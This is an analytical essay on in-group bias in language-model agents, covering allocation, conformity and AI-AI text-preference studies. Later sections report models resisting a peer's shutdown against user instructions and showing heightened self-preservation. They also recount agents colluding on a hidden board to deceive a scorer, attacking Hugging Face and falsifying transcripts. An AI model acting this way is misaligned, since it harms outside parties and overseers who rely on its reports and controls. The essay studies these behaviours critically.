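Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, such as a preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and had them divide rewards between other participants. They favoured members of their own group, although they knew only which group each person belonged to. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment, because it tests whether a meaningless label is enough to produce favouritism.

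Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the experiment with 64 language-model agents in two groups. (This is a different Wang from the one who evolved rewards for Cleanup.) Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Columns near one end favoured the first recipient at the second's expense, and columns near the middle treated them about equally. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents chose columns that favoured that recipient. They did so in all three kinds of table, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

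Judging by its name, the harshest table took two points from the outsider for every point it gave the insider. An agent that weighs insiders' points by *a* and outsiders' by *b* would favour the insider there whenever *b* is less than half of *a*. The result is therefore evidence of parochialism, but an agent could produce it without being hostile to outsiders.

The bias vanished when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. Agents then chose columns near the middle, much as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that models learn group bias from human text, and that a separate norm of consideration for humans suppresses it once a model identifies the others as human. They found that the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

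This reading is plausible, but the experiment does not establish where the norm came from. Post-training might have taught it, or the models might have learned from human text that favouring machines over people sounds bad. Finding out would require giving the same task to a model before and after post-training.

Post-training can also make a model refuse to take part in an experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points by group in 23.8% of trials in one version of the experiment. The rate fell to about 2% when the researchers gave the model either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality. When the model did answer, it favoured its own group modestly, and less so with the disagreeable personality. Refusals don't show how the model would have divided the points, so a study that counts only the answers may over-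 or underestimate the bias.

### When favouritism has a price

In most of these experiments, the agent has no stake in the outcome. It must divide points between two strangers who differ only in their labels, and it may use the labels because the prompt contains no other basis for choosing. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the bias survives when giving leaves the agent with less, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including several current ones.

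Chen put agents in societies of eight, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a record of who had given what to whom. Each agent then made separate decisions under different conditions. Favouritism is the number of points given to the insider minus the number given to the outsider, so it ranges from −10 to 10.

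A label alone produced a difference of up to 9.6 points when agents could not keep any points. Allowing agents to keep points reduced the difference in all twelve models that had shown a large effect, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Chen concludes that the large effect is mostly an artefact of the version in which agents cannot keep points, the only version Chen could find in earlier studies.

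Part of the fall, however, occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to divide. An agent that keeps four of its ten points can favour insiders by at most six. In a closer test of gpt-4.1-mini, agents kept about four points and favoured insiders by about 2.6. Insiders therefore still received roughly 72% of the points given away, compared with about 81% when giving did not reduce an agent's own points. Having to give up their own points made agents less generous to everyone, but it may have changed the relative treatment of the two groups much less than the drop suggests.

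History affected favouritism more than the label did. After ten rounds of watching one another, agents on most models favoured insiders by a further 3.5 to 8 points, even though giving now meant keeping fewer points. They also favoured strangers who shared their group's label. The same arithmetic inflates this effect, because agents with a history kept fewer points for themselves. But Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones, and these could reverse the favouritism.

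| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving costs points | History in which each group favours itself | History of even splits | History in which own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
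| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Agents that had seen their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group. This is hard to reconcile with fixed loyalty to one's own group, and Chen describes it as conformity to observed behaviour. When an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four weakest still favoured the insider.

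The three newest flagship models in the table split points evenly in live play. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 nevertheless copied favouritism when they saw others practise it. In live play they had seen only even splits, because they had opened with them. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side.

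Chen also tested how agents respond to attack. For five rounds, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. This had no general effect on how much agents favoured insiders, although people, as we saw earlier, mostly harm outsiders when they expect an attack. Some models favoured insiders more afterwards, and others favoured them less. When two members of the agent's own group mistreated it while the rest went along, agents on every model said they identified with the group less. On most models, they also stopped giving to its innocent members, and mostly kept the points instead of giving them to the other group.

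Agents showed little lasting preference for a particular group label. After an agent moved to another group, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to strangers from the new group than to strangers from the old one.

These results depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history in gpt-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted in the nine strongest OpenAI models under all four wordings that Chen tried.

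### Small preferences over many encounters

Even a slight preference could matter if agents work together for a long time. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026, not the author of the pricing study) simulated 500 turns among 20 agents, each labeled Kappa or Tilon. The simulation chose an agent's partner at random, and the agent could compliment that partner, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticize it or gossip. Each action changed the trust between agents, scored from 0 to 1, and the agents could see their scores.

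All six models tested treated insiders better when group labels were visible, and none showed any bias when the labels were hidden. By the end, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders by between 0.014 and 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing.

No model criticized or gossiped more when labels were visible. Five of the six showed bias mainly by complimenting or cooperating with insiders more often and staying neutral towards outsiders more often. Qwen3, the most biased, stayed neutral towards outsiders 30 percentage points more often. In a third condition, agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten turns. The bias did not increase significantly for any model, although it should have if competition for scarce resources made the agents more hostile.

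This is clear evidence of parochialism without hostility. The size of the trust gap is less informative, because it depends on the number of turns and on rules that Lee chose, such as how much a compliment raises trust. The models were also small (7 to 12 billion parameters).

Lee attributes the bias to human text but tested only post-trained models. Base models could not reliably produce answers in the required format. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the bias comes from pretraining.

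Lee's other paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), is closer to Tajfel's original design, with arbitrary groups and a single division of points. According to Chen, the agents again favoured their own group, but they lost nothing by giving.

### Believing one's own group

Favouritism can also affect whom a model believes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 models answered questions from nine task sets, ranging from comparing line lengths to solving logic puzzles. Before answering, a model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often it abandoned its own answer for theirs.

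They divided participants in three ways: into meaningless groups called Blue and Green, into AI assistants and humans, and into the model's own family and GPT models. The table compares the results with those of a 1990 experiment on humans by Abrams and colleagues, which used a similar design.

| Who gave the wrong answer | No groups mentioned | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green participants | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
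| AI assistants or humans | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT models | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of the three | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average with step-by-step reasoning | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| People (Abrams and colleagues) | 32% | 58% | 8% |

The models conformed more to their own group and less to the other group, as people do, but sharing a group affected them far less than it affected people. Meaningless colour labels reduced conformity to the other group more than real differences between model families did. This is odd if the models were judging their peers' reliability, and suggests that the label itself affected their answers.

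Humans were the exception, as an all-human majority was about as persuasive as one whose members had no labels, and the small difference was not statistically significant. *LLMs Trust Their Own* offers two explanations. One is that post-training rewards deference to people, which could cancel out the distrust of another group. The other is that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, which would make the two conditions nearly the same.

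Under either explanation, models still followed AI peers more often than humans (17.4% compared with 11.8%). In the allocation study, by contrast, describing the other group as human eliminated the bias. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can divide money fairly between two people and still trust one of them more on a factual question.

Distrusting the other group made the models more accurate because all the majorities in this experiment were wrong, but it would have made them less accurate if the majorities had been right. In a further test, one participant gave the correct answer. Having such an ally makes people conform much less, but it did not have this effect on the models. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, the model followed the majority even more often, in 21.4% of trials.

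When the models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity fell by half and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance, though the colours still had a slight effect. Agents that answer without reasoning may therefore be more biased than agents that reason first, even if both run on the same model.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar bias when models played characters. Each model received a description of a person to play, then two different wrong answers, one from a character similar to its own and one from a dissimilar character. It adopted the similar character's answer more often, especially when the two characters differed more in their similarity to its own. The preference almost disappeared without the descriptions. The most effective remedy was telling the models to judge arguments only on their logic. The favoured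 group was that of a fictional character, so the models were probably predicting whom such a person would believe.

### Text, post-training or the prompt

Imitation of human text best explains why the bias exists. It accounts for why models and web text show similar levels of bias, and why the bias reversed when GPT-2 was trained on Democratic instead of Republican posts. Savcisens (2025) also considers the training data the likely source in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on Hu and colleagues' study.

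But imitation doesn't predict how strong the bias will be in a particular task. Human text contains so much favouritism and fairness that almost any division of points would resemble something a person has written. Chen's experiments show that the bias depends heavily on details of the situation, such as whether agents can keep points and what they have seen others do. Some of the early results probably occurred because the task resembled a psychology experiment or a story about rival teams, and the model produced the behaviour expected in that setting.

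Post-training seems to reduce the bias, particularly against people, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues compared models from the same family, but partly with different prompts. The allocation and conformity studies did not compare models before and after post-training. The even-handedness of Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could result from their post-training, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra had also been post-trained, and showed some of the strongest favouritism in Chen's study.

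A better test would follow one model through its training. Researchers could save copies after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and give each copy the same task in the same words. The base model wouldn't need to follow instructions, because the prompt could be a transcript that stops just before an agent divides its points. The researchers could then compare the probabilities that each copy gives to the possible divisions. If the base model discriminates against humans and the final model doesn't, post-training has suppressed the bias. If neither does, the consideration for humans probably came from the pretraining text.

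Researchers could test the role of text directly by pretraining three small models, the first on ordinary text, the second on text without passages that praise "us" or disparage "them", and the third on text whose writers consistently prefer outsiders. If the third model favours outsiders when it divides points, that would be strong evidence that text determines how models act as well as how they write.

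Researchers could answer the conformity study's question about humans more simply by telling models that the unlabelled participants were a mixture of people and machines. The models could then no longer assume that those participants were human. If a human majority were still just as persuasive, that would support the deference explanation.

None of the point-division experiments let an agent give up its own points to take points from an outsider. They measure how much more an agent gives to insiders than to outsiders, so they don't distinguish indifference to outsiders from hostility toward them. A version with that option would be easy to run.

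### What text carries over from human evolution

Most training runs lack the conditions under which parochialism evolved in the simulations, but a model can still learn parochialism from human text. People have written about their loyalties for thousands of years, and their books and posts reflect their parochialism, whatever caused it.

A language model trained on human text also learns objections to group bias, such as the parable of the Good Samaritan, declarations of human rights and rules against nepotism. The prompt and post-training influence whether it writes as a parochial person or a tolerant one. This makes its parochialism easier to change than an inherited disposition, but also less predictable.

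Human text doesn't determine which group a model treats as its own, either. Most writing about AI is by people, who refer to machines as "they", so a model that merely continued their text would often side with humans against machines. To favour other AIs, a model must learn from its prompt or post-training that it is an AI, and then apply what it has learned about how people treat their own kind. The models in the conformity study did this to a small extent, and those in the allocation study stopped favouring other AI agents when the outsiders were human.

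The bias that a model brings from pretraining can then grow while agents work together, with no change to the model's parameters. Agents that start by favouring insiders leave a record of favouritism, which they and others later follow. The bias spreads more like a custom than a gene, and a record of fair dealing can reduce it. When Chen gave agents a history of even splits, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. A developer could try starting a new team's shared record with examples of fair dealing.

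## AI agents that favour or join other AI agents

Two copies of a language model are more alike than any human twins. If AI systems favoured their own kind as animals favour relatives, a model would help its copies most, then models from the same family, then other models, and people least. Researchers have found models that prefer machine-written text, models that protect other models, and hundreds of agents that joined a common effort, but little of this behaviour follows this order.

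### Choosing between human and machine prose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) each described every item, and the same five then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The prompt did not reveal who had written each description.

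GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote their product descriptions from that list, so the two versions contained much the same facts. For papers, the models read the full text and wrote an abstract of roughly the same length as the original. For films, they received only the title and year, so their plot summaries came from memory and may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

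Machine prose might convey an item's merits better than human prose. Laurito and colleagues therefore gave the same pairs of texts to 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, who didn't know which text came from a model. They counted as bias only the amount by which models chose machine text more often than people did.

| Writer of the machine text | Item | People chose it | Models chose it |
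|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. The human figures are rough because they come from so few people. The models' figures probably understate their preference, because some models often picked whichever text came first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first text would choose the machine text 50% of the time, whatever its preference. A model that picked the first text in 80% of trials and chose the machine text in 90% of the rest would choose the machine text only 58% of the time overall.

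In a letter about the study, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that the models may have been responding to a style rather than to the writer's identity. Yu also suggests that some of the human texts were less polished. Polish is a weak explanation for the gap on products, because the research assistants read the same advertisements and mostly preferred the human ones. The objection about style is harder to answer, because AI authorship and AI style always went together in this experiment. Laurito and colleagues also mention that the models may have marked down signs of class, race or nationality in some of the human writing.

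A person can also gain the advantage, unlike kinship, by having GPT-4 rewrite her advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call the price of doing so a "gate tax" on people who want a fair hearing from AI assistants. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own behalf and come to deal mainly with one another. Human sellers would lose business in both cases, even if the models had no attitude towards humans.

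### Do models prefer their own output?

If the preference worked like kinship, each model should like its own text best. Laurito and colleagues' data can test this, because the same five models did the writing and the choosing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, took the share of trials in which model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human one, and split it into parts:

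$$y_{ij} = m + g_i + s_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + \text{noise}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $g_i$ is how favourably the models as a group judge text by model $i$, and $s_j$ is how favourably model $j$ judges machine text in general. $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text. Since all five models judged all five sets of texts, $\gamma$ equals the average for models' judgements of their own texts minus the average for their judgements of other models' texts.

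| Item | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | $\gamma$ in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

For all three kinds of item together, $\gamma$ was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models may therefore have had no preference for their own text, or only a small one, but Żatuchin calculates that the analysis would have detected a preference of five points 97% of the time. For 4 of the 15 sets of texts, the model that chose the set most often was the one that had written it. Chance alone would give 3.

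GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, chose each other's text slightly less often than the rest of the pattern predicts. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. The models seem to prefer similar prose, and their relationship to the writer makes little difference. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest. The calculation uses public data, so others can check it, but it covers only models released by 2024.

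Other studies have used models as judges that grade answers, a common practice in AI development. Żatuchin's review of this work found mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Several studies excluded a judge's own answers and still found that it favoured models from its own family, by 3 to 12 points. Tan and colleagues found a much larger preference for a model's own text, but their models were choosing between passages to use in answering a question. A passage written by a model repeats claims the model would already make, and this overlap may explain the preference.

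Familiarity could explain much of this. According to Żatuchin, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and pretraining reduces it. A model can usually predict its own output easily, as well as the output of other models that learned from similar text. A judge that scored predictable text higher would thus tend to favour machine prose in general, and perhaps its own family's prose a little more. This would resemble favouritism towards relatives, but an unrelated writer with the same style would benefit equally.

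Familiarity can't explain every result. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chae and colleagues in which labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score, although the label doesn't alter the prose. In the conformity experiments in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models also followed a majority more often when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. To separate the effect of authorship from that of style, researchers could show models the same advertisements with true and false labels. Models should choose by the label if they prefer AI authors, and by the text if they prefer AI style.

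### Why copies can cooperate without kinship

Agents that do not care about one another at all may still cooperate if they make decisions in similar ways. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) shows how this works in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the first agent earns the following:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
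| First agent defects | 4 | 1 |

The first agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the second agent does. The same is true for the second, so two selfish agents both defect and earn 1 point each, although they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating.

Now suppose each agent receives a number measuring how differently the two make this decision, and cooperates if that number is no higher than the agent's own threshold. In the paper's simplest example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

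A developer might try to exploit this by lowering their agent's threshold to 0.9. That agent then defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 points on average. But the thresholds now differ by 0.1, so the other agent defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first agent's average by 0.3 points. The first agent therefore averages 2.9 points instead of 3. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, so neither developer has a reason to change their agent's threshold.

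Neither agent gives any weight to the other's payoff, so *a* is zero. The agents need no common ancestor or history of selection. Group markers become informative only in an evolving population, and even then a mutant can keep the marker and stop helping, as on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. An agent cannot keep the similarity signal and stop cooperating, because a policy that defects more often becomes less similar to its partner's.

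Two agents from different companies could therefore cooperate if they made decisions similarly, but an agent would give no special treatment to a copy of itself that someone had fine-tuned to defect. The agents need trustworthy information about their similarity. A mediator might supply it, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code. An agent that cooperates with anyone bearing its own model's name is relying on a marker, which is less reliable because copies of a model can work for clients who have given them conflicting instructions.

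Similarity makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Agents with thresholds of zero or below always defect, even against exact copies, and this outcome is also stable. Two neural networks that started with random policies and took turns learning the best response to each other usually ended up defecting. Networks learned to cooperate part of the time only if they had first been trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies.

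That training also teaches an agent to exploit partners unlike itself. People don't make decisions as language models do, and would find it hard to prove any similarity, so an agent that cooperates only with similar policies would tend to defect against people. It would behave parochially, although it would not be hostile to people in particular and would defect just as readily against an AI system that was different enough.

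Explanations based on kinship and on similarity predict different behaviour towards a partner that has no decision to make. An agent that values its relatives would still help such a partner, while an agent that cooperates only because its partner's policy depends on how similar the two agents are would have no reason to help.

### Protecting another model

A model facing shutdown is one such partner, since it may have no chance to return a favour. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether other models would protect a model in this position. The researchers gave models a goal and told them about their past interactions with another model, the peer, but did not ask them to protect it.

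All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against the user's instructions to keep a peer AI agent running. They did so more often if the peer had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected peers that they recognized as uncooperative. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when a peer was present.

These results are better evidence of a positive *a* than most of the point-division experiments, because the models disregarded their assigned goal in order to protect the peer. The models went against the user's wishes, but the abstract reports no attempts to harm the user for its own sake, so the results are not evidence of hostility.

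Role-play is one alternative explanation. Fiction contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off and stand by one another, and a prompt about an AI facing shutdown might lead a model to continue such a story. Chen's experiments are a reason to take this explanation seriously, because rewording the prompt could remove the effect of history in one model. The behaviour could be dangerous even if role-play is the cause, because a real deployment might resemble these stories.

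Models might also be reluctant to destroy anything useful. This would explain why they made more effort to protect cooperative peers, which are presumably more valuable to keep. Gratitude would explain that too, but it does not explain well why they protected uncooperative peers. The main findings alone are not enough to show which of these explanations is right.

Researchers could test whether a model protects a peer AI out of loyalty to AI systems or a general reluctance to destroy things by giving it the same instructions about a database, an ordinary program, or a human colleague's unfinished work. A model with a general reluctance should protect all of these about as much as the peer, while one loyal to AI systems should protect the peer more. To test for something like kinship, researchers could make the peer a copy of the model in some trials and another company's model in others,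 while keeping the peer's past behaviour the same.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. From July 8 to 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

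The trouble began with tasks that no agent could solve as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are like this, which they had not intended. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating, so they began working together to deceive it. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

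The agents often talked like members of a group. On finding the board, one wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another, in METR's paraphrase, called the participants a collective. *LLMs Trust Their Own* goes further, describing the agents as having developed a shared group identity and strong pressure to conform. They certainly developed rules. Agents assigned work to one another, asked others to hold off while they used shared equipment, and allowed vetoes. Of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. At least one agent declined after judging the activity malicious.

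Some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the rest. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that the group recruited "sacrificial" agents for this purpose. One agent concluded that it would learn nothing from such an experiment because it would no longer be running, but went ahead because this would help its peers. METR uses the word "altruistic" in its paraphrase of the agent's reasoning.

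It is less clear how much these agents gave up. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left. They told at least one that it had no score to lose, since it had already seen an answer it was not supposed to have, and that its help could save hundreds of others. Even a very small *a* is enough to justify helping in that situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent still has a 2% chance of passing, and that giving it up would raise the chances of 500 others by 0.2 percentage points each. The others would gain one expected pass in total, so the agent should make the sacrifice if it values another agent's success at more than a fiftieth of its own.

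One agent with more to lose had proposed one of these experiments, and other agents had carried it out. But when its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task, decided that the likely benefit was too small, and dropped the plan minutes before submitting its answer, so its commitment to the group apparently had limits.

Several things other than loyalty to fellow AIs could have held the group together. Most of its members had the same problem, because each wanted to get past the same scorer, and what one discovered could help all of them. Agents that had the same task sometimes formed teams, so at least some of the subgroups followed tasks. METR also notes that the agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and that according to one OpenAI researcher they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. (The investigators could not look into that training.)

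Treating the 700 agents as independent decision-makers would also be misleading, because copies of one model that read similar messages will tend to reach similar conclusions. A single disposition may therefore account for most of the participation. METR suggests that this similarity also helped the agents communicate, because they seemed to understand messages that were far too terse for an outsider. Unlike the agents in similarity-based cooperation, they did not need to make their help depend on a measure of similarity, because a common goal was reason enough to share discoveries.

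### Why the agents attacked an outsider

Hugging Face was not a rival of the agents and had done nothing to them. According to METR, the agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that understanding the scorer mattered more to them than stealing test answers, the aim reported earlier in Fortune (2026). Greenblatt also reports that understanding the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other motives included finding solutions to specific tasks and gaining access to shared resources. METR adds that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

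The attack looks much more like indifference than hostility, since none of the motives METR describes is a wish to do damage for its own sake. A company employee quoted by Fortune said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The main coordinator of the group's cheating research hoped the intrusion would give access to the programs used in the test. After the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face, although its record ends soon afterwards. Activity on the board also fell, but this is weak evidence about motive because many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment for unknown reasons.

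The agents may even have given outsiders' interests some weight. METR reports that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful. An agent with a small positive *b* would do the same if it expected a large enough gain for itself and its peers. But an agent may also recognize that an act is wrong without this affecting its choices, so *b* could be zero. The damage to Hugging Face was the same in either case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack also harmed OpenAI's own systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents accessed other third parties' systems.

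The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' perspective, and they warn that the examples it selected may portray the agents' reasoning too charitably. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. Even an accurate and complete transcript would not show a motive that an agent never wrote down.

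More importantly, the incident was not an experiment. Hugging Face seemed useful to the agents throughout the period when they chose to attack it, so nobody saw how they would have treated an outsider that had nothing they wanted. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. OpenAI has deactivated the main model, and the investigators could not query it.

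The agents also didn't have to choose between helping other AIs and helping people with the same problem. They might have joined a message board full of human test-takers just as readily. Researchers could test this by recreating the situation in a sealed simulation and varying who seems to be writing the messages: copies of the model, other companies' models, or people. They could also vary whether the outsider has useful information and whether attacking it uses up an agent's own budget. If agents joined people as readily as copies and left alone a target with no useful information, a shared goal and indifference to outsiders would be enough to explain what happened in July. If they helped only other AIs, or used their budget to damage a target with no useful information, the comparison with human parochialism would become much more plausible.
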